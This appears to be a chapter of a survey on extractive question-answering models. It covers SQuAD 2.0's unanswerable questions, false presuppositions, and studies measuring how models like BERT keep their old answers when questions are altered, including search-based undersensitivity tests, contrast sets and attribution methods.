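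In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three models, giving each a no-answer option and a threshold for using it. The best model scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5, so the model was closer to the score for never answering than to human performance. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, only 5.4 points below people. Questions that a program had made unanswerable were much easier for the models. The human score comes from a majority vote among several workers, which removes some individual mistakes.

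When the best model wrongly answered unanswerable questions, 54.9 percent of its answers exactly matched the plausible answers that crowdworkers had highlighted. For people, the figure was 46.4 percent. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't mean that people fell for the questions as often as the model did. But when people did go wrong, they often chose the highlighted answer, which suggests that the wording misleads any hurried reader.

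Models closed the gap within about three years. BERT reached 81.9 F1, according to its developers' figures, which Welbl and colleagues cite. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) found that a later model, Retro-Reader, correctly judged whether a question had an answer 94.1 percent of the time. A classifier that saw only the question reached 63.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. The question's wording therefore helps a little, but Retro-Reader must have used the paragraph to do so much better.

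By January 2021, several models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0. IE-Net, a system from June 2021, was still first on Stanford University's leaderboard in May 2024, with 93.2 F1. Mislabelled questions may account for as much as half of the remaining 6.8 points, so the benchmark can no longer do much to separate the best models. Models trained on it may still miss some changes to a question, because a crowdworker wrote each test question once, without searching for the wording most likely to mislead a particular model.

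### Why the model should abstain

In SQuAD 2.0, abstention is the correct response when the passage doesn't contain the answer, because the passage is by convention the only permitted source. The instructions asked for questions that were impossible to answer "based on the paragraph alone", so a question could qualify even if it had an answer elsewhere. A model that named Alexandre Yersin as the discoverer of *Y. pestis* would be correct, but it would score zero because the passage doesn't name him.

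The convention makes sense for a test of reading because anyone with the paragraph can check the label, and a model can't make up for poor reading with memorized facts. Users of an extractive model also reasonably expect the document to support any answer copied from it, so returning an unsupported span is misleading even if the answer happens to be true.

It is harder to tell why a model kept its original answer if it could have learned that answer in training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a test that edits the passage instead of the question, for instance by negating the sentence that contains the answer, putting it in the future tense or adding a verb such as "may". In this test, models largely ignored the edits and returned the original answer. They may have misread the passage or remembered the answer from training. When several passages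 disagreed, the models relied on what they had learned in training.

Suppose a passage is edited to deny that gravity makes precipitation fall. The answer "gravity" is still true of the world, but it is wrong if answers must come from the passage. Giving the same answer after the edit is clear evidence of careless reading only if the model was required to go by the passage, and a large language model has to be given that rule. Some edits also may not make the original answer wrong. If the passage says that Anna Brandt "may have built" the lighthouse in 1871, "1871" is still the best answer available.

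Models can also wrongly abstain when a question's meaning has not changed. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) tests models on questions in which only the inflections of words differ, such as a plural in place of a singular. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were more fragile than those trained on SQuAD 1.1, and BERT in particular tended to switch to "no answer". The paper suggests that the no-answer option takes up some of the space previously occupied by answers, so a small change more easily pushes a question into it. Someone who writes in a nonstandard dialect or is still learning English could then receive no answer to a clear question.

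### What real users ask

The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the paragraph in front of them. Real users ask because they don't know the answer, and they often don't know whether a given document contains it. In Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages, about half of the training questions have no answer on the page.

Asai and Choi examined 450 of these unanswerable questions and found that the largest group, 38 percent, were too vague, subjective or badly formed to have a definite answer. Another 25 percent had a simple factual answer that was available elsewhere, usually outside Wikipedia. For example, one user asked for the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The answer is September 11, 2018, but the Wikipedia page did not give it. A further 20 percent needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph offered, and 6 percent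 needed facts from several places. For 8 percent, the annotators had missed an answer that was on the page.

In these cases, "no answer" often means only that the system looked in the wrong place or that the rules required a single span. Asai and Choi recommend searching more sources and letting models write their answers. This is a reasonable objection to the convention as a design for a search engine, but it does not make an unsupported span correct. One of their examples closely resembles overstability. A user asked who sang "Angel of My Life", but the page was about "My Life", a different song, by Billy Joel. The model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence, as an overstable model would if someone had changed a question about "My Life" to ask about "Angel of My Life".

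Judging answerability was also harder on these questions. The best model Asai and Choi compared was right 82.5 percent of the time on Natural Questions, well below Retro-Reader's figure on SQuAD 2.0. A classifier given only the question reached 72.7 percent, partly because many questions were obviously vague or asked for lists, such as the "top 10 air defense systems in the world". So good performance on the crowdworkers' questions does not show that a model will abstain when it should on questions from real users.

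A wrong answer about a privacy policy can do real harm. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers the store pages of 35 mobile apps, but not the privacy policies, and asked what they would want to know about each app. Seven experts with legal training then looked for the answers in the policies. Of the 1,750 questions, 573 had no answer there, and the experts sorted these by cause. About 4 percent were incomprehensible. Of the rest, half were questions one could expect a privacy policy to answer, 33.1 percent concerned privacy but did not belong in a policy ("has Viber had any privacy breaches in the past?"), and 16.9 percent were about something else, such as how much space the app takes up.

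About a third of the questions that a policy could be expected to answer were vague or ambiguous. Nearly all the others were ordinary questions that other companies' policies answer but this one did not. By these figures, such omissions account for roughly 31 percent of all the unanswerable questions. Declining to answer is legally defensible, but Ravichander and colleagues observe that it is seldom useful in practice. They suggest that a system should respond differently depending on why a question is unanswerable. If a policy doesn't mention selling data when most policies do, that is worth knowing about the app. A user can't learn this from a bare "unanswerable", because a badly worded question would get the same reply.

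### Questions with false presuppositions

A presupposition is an assumption that a question takes for granted. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that some linguist invented it. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) report in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that Google answered this question with Thomas Edison in January 2021. Bing gave "1896" as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, which she did not discover. The lightbulb question works like an altered version of "Who invented the lightbulb?", because replacing "who" with "which linguist" makes the original answer wrong, but Google still gave it.

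Estimates of how common such questions are differ widely:

| Source of the questions | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Natural Questions | 30% of 100 unanswerable questions with words like "who" or "when" | Presuppositions that the page does not support |
| Asai and Choi, Natural Questions | 3% of 450 unanswerable questions | Incorrect presuppositions |
| Ravichander and colleagues, Natural Questions | 2% of 100 unanswerable questions | False presuppositions |

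Much of the difference comes from definitions. Kim and colleagues count any presupposition that a reader could not verify from the page, whether or not it is true. They also treat question words as a source of presuppositions, so that "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone. Presuppositions of this kind account for 19 of their 30 cases. By this definition, "When did Anna Brandt paint the lighthouse?" also has an unverifiable presupposition, as do many other unanswerable questions. The two low figures count only false presuppositions, and they probably understate the problem, because the makers of Natural Questions had already filtered out questions with clearly false ones. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false presuppositions in 25 percent of questions collected from online forums. People asking about an unfamiliar subject are presumably more likely to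 get something wrong in the question.

SQuAD 2.0 gives all these questions the same label, unanswerable. "Who discovered Y. pestis?" makes a true assumption but needs another source to answer it. The question about the linguist makes a false assumption, so no source could answer it. An extractive reading model should abstain on both, but a helpful librarian would respond differently to each.

### When to correct the question

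Kim and colleagues tested whether people prefer an explanation to a bare refusal. They chose 100 questions that were unanswerable because of a failed presupposition and showed five raters different replies side by side. For "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel", one reply was simply that the question was unanswerable. Another added that the system could not verify that anyone sells these animals. A third gave a random sentence about the squirrel as its reason, to check that raters did not just prefer longer replies. The fourth came from a system that searched all of Wikipedia. The raters preferred the explanation of the failed presupposition to each alternative, and their preference for it over the bare refusal was particularly strong.

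This is good evidence that such explanations are welcome when they are right. But the researchers wrote them by hand, and chose questions whose presuppositions they were confident about. Producing the explanations automatically is much harder. Their best program for checking presuppositions against a Wikipedia page was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for always guessing the more common label. Yu and colleagues likewise found that models could identify presuppositions moderately well but did poorly at judging whether they were true, largely because the models failed to find the relevant evidence.

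A wrong correction can be worse than no correction, because it tells users that a true belief is false. Kim and colleagues therefore worded their explanations as "we could not verify that" instead of "it is false that". A single document rarely refutes an assumption, and the missing fact may well be in another document. If asked when Anna Brandt painted the lighthouse, a system should not claim that she never painted it, but could reply that she built it in 1871 and that the passage gives no date for any painting.

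A firmer correction makes sense when the source contradicts the question's assumption, or when the system has reliable knowledge from elsewhere and may use it. If a user asks which linguist invented the lightbulb, the system can reply that Edison, who is usually credited, was not a linguist. If the question is vague or makes no sense, it is better to ask what the user meant. An extractive reading model cannot give any of these replies, but abstaining is still better than returning "Thomas Edison", which could leave the user believing that Edison was a linguist.

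## Searching for altered questions that keep the old answer

One passage describes how Spanish settlers attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answers "San Mateo" with a confidence of 0.98. If "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT still answers "San Mateo", and its confidence rises to 0.99. This model's training included the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, so it could have abstained.

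Welbl and colleagues found the Oppenheimer question with an automatic search and then measured how often such searches succeed. Their error rates are the most direct measurement of overstability in extractive reading models. They wanted questions that a person could understand, because earlier tests had deleted most of a question's words and left fragments with no agreed correct response.

The researchers first searched the SQuAD 2.0 training set for existing questions that would keep the old answer. In one case, BERT gave "Catholic orthodoxy" a probability of 0.78 when asked what religion the Normans were, and 0.84 when asked "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?" Such questions were rare, so the researchers altered the original questions instead.

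### How the search works

The search swaps words and names as in the previous section, replacing each name with another of the same type, such as one country with another. Welbl and colleagues collected the replacements from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, using a program that labels names and parts of speech. This gave them an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.

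Welbl and colleagues excluded some parts of speech from the search, including articles, prepositions, question words and past-tense verbs, because swapping them often changed little or broke the grammar. The search would therefore not normally replace "patronized" with "betrayed", although they use this swap to illustrate their method.

For each question, the search goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the original question and record its answer and the answer's probability. If the model abstains, skip the question.
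2. Pick up to $\eta$ replacements at random, make an altered question with each, and run the model on all of them.
3. If an altered question gives the old answer a higher probability than the original did, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise, keep the five most promising altered questions, replace something else in each, and test again. Give up after $\rho$ rounds.

Keeping only the best few candidates at each round is called beam search, and here the beam has a width $b$ of 5. Two rounds can turn "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" into "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?" Trying every combination of replacements would soon become impossible, but the beam limits the work to at most

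$$b \cdot \rho \cdot \eta$$

runs of the model per question. With 256 candidates and six rounds, the limit is 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs. With 32 candidates and one round, it is 160. The search uses only the probabilities that the model outputs, so Welbl and colleagues did not need access to its parameters.

### What counts as a success

Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer to the original question $q$ about passage $t$. An altered question $q'$ counts as a success if the model still answers $\hat{y}$ and

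$$P(\hat{y} \mid t, q') > P(\hat{y} \mid t, q)$$

This condition is stricter than the definition of overstability, which only requires that the answer stay the same when it should change. Suppose a model answers "1871" with probability 0.84 when asked "When did Anna Brandt build the Port Ellery lighthouse?" The table shows three alterations with made-up probabilities:

| Altered question | Model's response | Probability of "1871" | Overstable? | Counted? |
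|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did Carl Lund build the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | "1871" | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| "When did Maria Holm build the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | "1871" | 0.79 | Yes | No |
| "When did Anna Brandt build the Cape Town lighthouse?" | Abstains | 0.30 | No | No |

The answer about Maria Holm is as wrong as the one about Carl Lund, but the search doesn't count it because the probability fell slightly. If the search finds only alterations of this kind, the original question is counted as one the model handled well. The error rates therefore miss some overstable answers, which is why Welbl and colleagues call their condition conservative.

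(A rise in probability does not always guarantee that the answer stays the same. If the old answer had a probability above one half, no other answer can overtake it while it rises. One that rises from 0.38 to 0.40 could still lose to another answer, so below one half it also matters which answer comes first.)

### The error rates

The undersensitivity error rate is the share of answered questions for which the search succeeds at least once. Welbl and colleagues computed it on SQuAD 2.0's development questions, which their models had not seen in training, and on NewsQA, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions about CNN articles.

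| Model | Dataset | Replacements | Search budget | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | 32 candidates, one round | 34% |
| BERT Large | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | 256 candidates, six rounds | 54.7% |
| BERT Large | SQuAD 2.0 | Same part of speech | 32 candidates, one round | Over 60% |
| BERT Large | SQuAD 2.0 | Same part of speech | Larger budgets | Up to 95% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | 256 candidates, six rounds | 34.5% |
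| BERT Base | NewsQA | Names | 256 candidates | 37.3% |

Trying more candidate names raises the error rate, but each doubling adds less. BERT Large's error rate on SQuAD 2.0 was 44.0 percent with 32 names, 50.3 percent with 64, 52.7 percent with 128 and 54.7 percent with 256. Changing the list of names made little difference, since the rate with 256 names from an entirely new Wikipedia list was still 51.7 percent.

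The BERT Large in these tests was somewhat weaker than usual, scoring an F1 of 76.5 on the development questions. Welbl and colleagues had held back part of the training data for tuning, and an earlier version trained on all of it reached 81.4. They also report that models with better scores tend to be less overstable, so the stronger version might have had a slightly lower error rate.

The rates on the two datasets are not directly comparable, so the lower rate on NewsQA does not show that BERT is better at noticing altered questions about news than about Wikipedia. The NewsQA model was the smaller BERT Base, and it gave exactly correct answers to only 45.7 percent of the original questions. The news articles are also much longer.

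Welbl and colleagues also ran the small search, with 32 names and one round, on SQuAD 1.1. The error rate was 70 percent, about twice the 34 percent on SQuAD 2.0. They plausibly attribute the difference to the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's training data. But a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot abstain, so the 70 percent is hard to interpret as an error rate. The model also can't shift probability to "no answer" when a question is doubtful, which makes it easier for the old span to gain probability.

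### How many of the successes are real?

In the hand check of 100 successes described in the previous section, 84 percent of the name swaps and 51 percent of the part-of-speech swaps produced a sensible question with a different answer or none. A rough correction multiplies each error rate by the share of valid questions. This gives 0.547 × 0.84, or about 0.46, for name swaps and 0.95 × 0.51, or about 0.48, for part-of-speech swaps, if the 95 percent and the hand check refer to the same budget. The much higher error rate for part-of-speech swaps therefore seems to come largely from invalid questions.

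The corrected figures could be too low because the search stops at the first alteration that succeeds. If that alteration produces a bad question, the search may miss a valid one, and Welbl and colleagues observed that vulnerable questions often had several successful alterations. With a sample of 100, the valid share of name swaps could also plausibly be between about 75 and 90 percent.

On the other hand, the annotators were generous about what counts as valid:

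| Original question | Replacement | BERT's answer | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What ethnic neighborhood in Fresno had primarily Japanese residents in 1940?" | "Kilbride" for "Fresno" | "Chinatown" | 0.998, 0.999 |
| "The Mitchell Tower is designed to look like what Oxford tower?" | "MIT" for "Mitchell Tower" | "Magdalen Tower" | 0.96, 0.97 |
| "What city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia?" | "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" for "Australia" | "Melbourne" | 0.63, 0.75 |
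| "What percentage of Victorians are Christian?" | "Girlish" for "Christian" | "61.1%" | 0.92, 0.93 |
| "What is Jacksonville's hottest recorded temperature?" | "atm" for "temperature" | "104°F" | 0.60, 0.62 |

They labelled all five valid. The question about Kilbride is a fair test, but many people would call the last one incoherent, and it's not obvious what "the cricket ground of the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" would be. A stricter annotator would have found lower shares.

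The error rate also includes questions that BERT had already answered wrongly, which do not meet the definition of overstability. Only 56.4 percent of BERT's answers to vulnerable questions were exactly right before the alteration. BERT's other scores give an estimate of the error rate among correct answers. It answered 70.1 percent of the answerable questions exactly right and gave an answer to 24.0 percent of the unanswerable ones, and the development set contains about equal numbers of each, so between 57 and 75 percent of all the answers it gave were right. The error rate among those right answers is therefore between 41 and 55 percent, or 35 to 46 percent after the correction for bad questions.

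For about two-fifths of the questions that BERT answered correctly, a search could find a reasonable altered question that made the model more confident in the same answer, even though it was now wrong. This rate is well below the published 54.7 percent, and even further below 95 percent, but it is poor for a model with a no-answer option.

### Which questions were vulnerable

BERT was less confident in its original answers to the vulnerable questions, giving them an average probability of 72.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for questions on which the search failed. After the alteration, the average for the vulnerable questions rose to 78.2 percent, and it would have been higher if the search had continued past its first success.

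Some of this difference probably comes from the success condition. An answer with a probability of 0.99 has much less room to rise than one at 0.60, and an alteration that leaves it at 0.98 doesn't count as a success. The low original confidence on vulnerable questions is therefore weak evidence that confident answers are safe, and the Fort Caroline and Fresno examples show that they are not always safe.

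Vulnerable questions were slightly longer than the others, averaging 12.3 words and punctuation marks compared with 11.1, perhaps because longer questions contain more that the search can replace. Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1 percent of the vulnerable questions and 56.4 percent of the others. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" reveals less about the type of answer than "where" or "when" does, so the model has to use more of the question. The search could successfully replace names of all kinds, especially those of countries, cities and other political places.

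The search also succeeded on many of the same questions in different models. BERT was vulnerable on 90.7 percent of the questions on which RoBERTa was vulnerable, compared with 54.7 percent of questions overall. But when Welbl and colleagues gave BERT the altered questions that had worked on RoBERTa, only 17.5 percent met the success condition. The original question and its passage seem to largely determine whether a model can be fooled, but which altered wording fools it seems to depend on the model. The 17.5 percent also excludes any altered questions on which BERT kept its answer with a lower probability, and there may have been many of these.

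### The worst case and the average case

The error rate of 54.7 percent is a worst-case measure, because the search may try thousands of alterations and needs only one to succeed. It is not the percentage of name swaps after which BERT keeps its answer.

Suppose a model had the same chance $p$ of failing on each altered question, independently of the others. The chance that it fails on at least one of 32 would be $1 - (1-p)^{32}$, which equals 34 percent when $p$ is about 1.3 percent, or one in 77. A model that rarely fails on a single altered question could therefore have the same error rate that BERT had with the small search.

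But on the same assumption, 256 candidates would raise the error rate to about 96 percent in the first round alone. The actual rate after six rounds was 54.7 percent, so some questions must be vulnerable to many replacements and others to almost none. These figures are not enough to calculate the average success rate of a single swap, which Welbl and colleagues do not report.

Measuring average behaviour requires making the same kind of change to every question and counting all the results. In *Does it care what you asked?*, Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018) did this with the verbs in SQuAD's development questions. They replaced each verb with its WordNet antonym, or with a random verb if it had none, and negated auxiliary verbs such as "is". For example, "How many teams participate in the Notre Dame Bookstore Basketball tournament?" became a question about how many teams drop out. They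 tested a reading model that Danqi Chen and colleagues published in 2017.

The model kept its answer in 90.5 percent of cases, and without a search for alterations that raise confidence, its average confidence barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60. The 90.5 percent is not an error rate, because the model could not abstain, random verbs can produce nonsense, and the count includes answers that changed slightly, such as "18th" for "18th overall".

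Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested BERT Base models that could abstain. They trained one model on each of five datasets, then negated every test question by adding "n't" or "never", so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They kept the original answers as the reference, which makes a high score a bad sign:

| Training and test data | F1 on original questions | F1 against the old answers after negation |
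|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| QuAC (questions from conversations) | 33.3 | 16.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 |

Dividing the second score by the first, Sen and Saffari estimate that four of the models gave the old answer between 48 and 94 percent of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model did so less than 3 percent of the time. (A model that abstained on every question would score about 50 on the full SQuAD 2.0 set, so the 2.0 presumably covers only questions that originally had an answer. The ratios are therefore approximate.)

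Sen and Saffari attribute the SQuAD 2.0 model's good result to a quirk of its training data, so the result doesn't show that the model understands negation. In that data, 85 percent of questions with "n't" and 89 percent of those with "never" are unanswerable, so a model can do well by abstaining whenever it meets one of these words. In the other four datasets, the shares range from 6 to 48 percent. The search supports their explanation. Another BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 was vulnerable to name swaps on more than half of the questions it answered, and names don't signal that a question is unanswerable the way these negation words do.

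An average shows how often a certain kind of change is likely to cause trouble. A search is more useful for testing whether a model reliably takes in the whole question, because one clear failure shows that it sometimes doesn't. But a search can produce a lower rate than an average. On NewsQA, BERT Base kept about 87 percent of its score after negation, while the search with names succeeded on only 37.3 percent of questions. The edits were different, and the search also required the model's confidence to rise.

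### Editing questions by hand

Both approaches rely on automatic edits, which produce some nonsense, and people can write better ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the makers of a dataset slightly edit questions from its test set, usually so that the correct answer changes. Each resulting group of similar examples is called a contrast set. In one example, the passage states that the athlete Deion Sanders played in the 1992 World Series. The original question, "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?", has the answer "no" in the dataset, and the edited question, "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", has the answer "yes".

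The editors worked without looking at a model's responses because Gardner and colleagues wanted to avoid a test that reflected one model's weaknesses. Altered questions transferred poorly from RoBERTa to BERT, which suggests that this concern was justified. Most edits took one to three minutes.

They measured performance on the edited examples and also consistency, the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. Four of their ten datasets test reading in a form close to SQuAD's:

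| Dataset | What it tests | Model | Original score | Score after edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

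The scores are F1 for Quoref and DROP, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for BoolQ. Consistency is not comparable across rows, because it falls as sets get larger and give a model more chances to make a mistake. A BoolQ set has nearly five edited questions on average, while a ROPES set has one.

Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 pairs from some of the datasets, each answering only examples written by others. On ROPES, their score fell 3.0 points after the edits, while the model's fell 15.2. On Quoref, theirs fell 6.8 and the model's fell 15.1, so the edited Quoref examples were probably somewhat harder than the originals.

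These drops reflect more than overstability. Many of the edits changed the passage instead of the question, and some made the task harder by adding a step, as when "What is the name of the person" became "What is the name of the father of the person". The scores also don't distinguish a model that repeated its old answer from one that gave a new wrong answer. For DROP, Gardner and colleagues broke down a sample of 100 edits by type. The model scored 67.5 F1 on edits that added a step, 53.2 on those that reversed a meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. Reversing a meaning hurt the model more than adding a step, even though it leaves the question about as long and complicated as before, so extra difficulty was not the main cause of the errors.

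Errors on BoolQ are easier to interpret because each question has only two possible answers. If a model answers the original question correctly and an edit reverses the correct answer, a wrong answer to the edited question must be the old one. RoBERTa was wrong on 28.9 percent of the edited questions. A model that ignored every edit would have done far worse, so RoBERTa usually responded to the change when a person had written the question without trying to make it fail.

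Contrast sets can reveal that a model fails on questions close to a given one, but passing one doesn't prove that the model would handle every other change, as Gardner and colleagues point out. The same limit applies to a search that finds no failures.

### Later tests

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow, so later work automated part of it. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) breaks a question into the steps needed to answer it, such as finding two dates and then comparing them. It then changes, removes or adds a step to produce a new question about the same passage, with a different answer. This avoids the main weakness of random replacement because it alters what the question asks for instead of inserting an arbitrary word.

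*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) keeps the question and edits the passage so that a different span becomes correct. The model has to answer both versions correctly, so the test is fair even to models that cannot abstain.

Altered questions cause an additional problem when a system has to find its own passage. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) tests systems that retrieve text from a large collection and then read it. If the retrieval program treats an altered question like the original, it may retrieve text that answers only the original, and even an accurate reading model then cannot find the new answer. In the paper, training the retrieval program to distinguish paraphrases from questions with a different meaning improved results on the edited questions without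 lowering them on the ordinary test questions from Natural Questions.

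## Why the answer and the confidence survive the change

When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in a question, BERT kept the answer "San Mateo" and became slightly more confident in it. The answer and the confidence need separate explanations, because a model might keep its answer when no other span fits the new question better, but one would still expect its confidence to fall.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true. Some concern how the model chooses a span, and others what its confidence measures.

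### Deleting words from the question

The model may make little use of most of the question. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this by deleting words from SQuAD questions while leaving the passages unchanged. They used the same 2017 reading model that Rychalska and colleagues tested by replacing verbs.

Their method, input reduction, defines a word's importance as the confidence that the model loses without it. If $q_{-i}$ is the question without word $i$, and $\hat{y}$ is the original answer, the importance of the word is

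$$g_i = P(\hat{y} \mid t, q) - P(\hat{y} \mid t, q_{-i})$$

The program deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words and repeats, stopping before the answer changes. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated the importance of all the words at once from the model's gradient, which measures how fast the confidence changes as each word's vector changes. They also used a beam search to find the shortest question that kept the answer.

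SQuAD questions average about 12 words and punctuation marks, and the shortened ones averaged 2.27. The model's confidence fell only slightly overall, and sometimes it rose. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his "Colorado Springs experiments". The model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

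Unlike the model, people could not reliably answer the shortened questions. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, one group of crowdworkers scored an F1 of 80.58 with the full questions, and another group scored 31.72 with the shortened ones. The remaining words also looked almost arbitrary to workers, who preferred a shortened question to one of the same length made by random deletion only 53.7 percent of the time.

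A question can lose its meaning after a single word is deleted. One passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the program deleted "Broncos" first. The remaining question doesn't identify a team, but the model still chose Stanford University with almost the same confidence.

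These results show that a few words are enough to produce the answer, but not that replacing the deleted words would have no effect. The model might well have answered "San Jose State" to a question about the Panthers, because "Panthers" would have directed it to a different sentence, whereas deleting "Broncos" did not. The finding is how short the questions became, not that the answers stayed the same, because the program stops before the answer changes.

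Welbl and colleagues object that stripped questions are unnatural, so it is unclear how a model should respond to them. A question reduced to "Did" has no correct answer, and this model could not abstain. Their own search avoids this problem by producing full questions. By the estimate in the previous section, BERT was still vulnerable to a reasonable altered question on about two-fifths of the questions it had answered correctly. However, RoBERTa correctly answered most of the yes-or-no questions that people had edited by hand. This suggests that these models do use the question but give too little weight to some of its words.

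### Which words carry the weight

A method called integrated gradients can estimate how much each word contributes to an answer. It starts from an input without information, such as an empty question about the same passage, and moves gradually to the real question. At each point it measures how fast the probability of the answer changes with each word, and it averages these rates along the way. Let $F$ be the probability of the answer, $x$ the real question, $x'$ the empty one and $\alpha$ the fraction of the distance covered. The contribution of word $i$ is

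$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here is a made-up example with two words, each represented by one number that is 0 if the word is absent and 1 if it is present. Suppose the probability of "1871" is

$$F = 0.1 + 0.6\,x_{\text{when}} + 0.2\,x_{\text{when}}\,x_{\text{Brandt}}$$

The probability is 0.1 for the empty question and 0.9 for the full one. Between them, the numbers for both words equal $\alpha$. The rate for "when" is $0.6 + 0.2\alpha$, which averages 0.7, and the rate for "Brandt" is $0.2\alpha$, which averages 0.1. These contributions add up to 0.8, the whole rise in probability. "When" accounts for seven-eighths of it, so a model like this would hardly react to another surname.

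Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied the method to three models, which answered questions about images, tables and passages. The image model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, although most of the words in the question contributed almost nothing to the answer. It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were and when asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

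Across the dataset, the words that contributed most to the model's answers were usually general ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often contributed very little. The researchers then replaced the subject of each question with one of ten nouns that consistently contributed little, including "copyrights" and "mornings". When the model had answered the original question correctly, it kept its answer 75.6 percent of the time.

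This figure overstates the failure, because many of the replacements turn the question into nonsense. The model also had to choose from a list of 3,000 common answers and could not decline to answer. Some of its answers hardly depended on the question. With an empty question it retained 44.3 percent of its original accuracy, and with every word deleted except "color" it retained more than half.

The model was still sensitive to some changes in wording. Putting "in not many words" before every question lowered its accuracy from 61.1 to 32.5 percent, even though the phrase doesn't change what is being asked. The phrase contains general words that the model relied on, so the same uneven weighting can cause both overstability and oversensitivity.

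For reading models, the most direct evidence comes from AddSent, the procedure that appends a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such sentences with a model that scored 84.6 F1 on SQuAD. The sentences misled the model 37 percent of the time when they lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to its original answer, and 60 percent of the time otherwise.

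One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high contribution. The model ignored an added sentence about New Zealand but was misled by a version that kept "Australia". In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low contribution, and an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. So the model checked some words against the text, but a person could not easily have guessed which ones.

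### Answer type and shared words

One reason training produces such a model is that many questions can be answered without most of their words. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. "When" indicates that the answer is a date, and the dates nearest to "St. Kazimierz Church", 1688–1692, are correct, so one can answer without understanding "building activity".

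Weissenborn and colleagues built a model that does little more than this. It gives each span of up to ten words a score

$$g(s,e) = g_{\text{type}}(s,e) + g_{\text{context}}(s,e)$$

where $s$ and $e$ are its first and last words. The type score measures how well the span suits the question word, or the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The context score depends on how many of the surrounding words also occur in the question or resemble words that do, with more weight for words that are rare in the passage. A second model, FastQA, used the same information about shared words but also processed the passage in order. It performed about as well as much more complicated systems, and its answers mostly followed the same simple rule.

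The lighthouse passage reads, "Anna Brandt built the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1871, and her son repaired it in 1902." If the question is "When did Carl Lund build the Port Ellery lighthouse?", the candidates are the two dates, and the rule favors "1871" because "Port Ellery lighthouse" stands right before it. The original question also shared the words "Anna Brandt" with the passage, so the swap removes two matches, but "1871" still scores well above "1902". Because the rule only counts matches, the absence of "Carl Lund" from the passage doesn't count against any answer.

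The rule does better when the passage answers the new question. If someone asks when her son repaired the lighthouse, "son" and "repaired" appear near "1902" in the passage. A model of this kind should therefore fail most often when the new words appear nowhere in the passage, as with most of Welbl and colleagues' swapped names.

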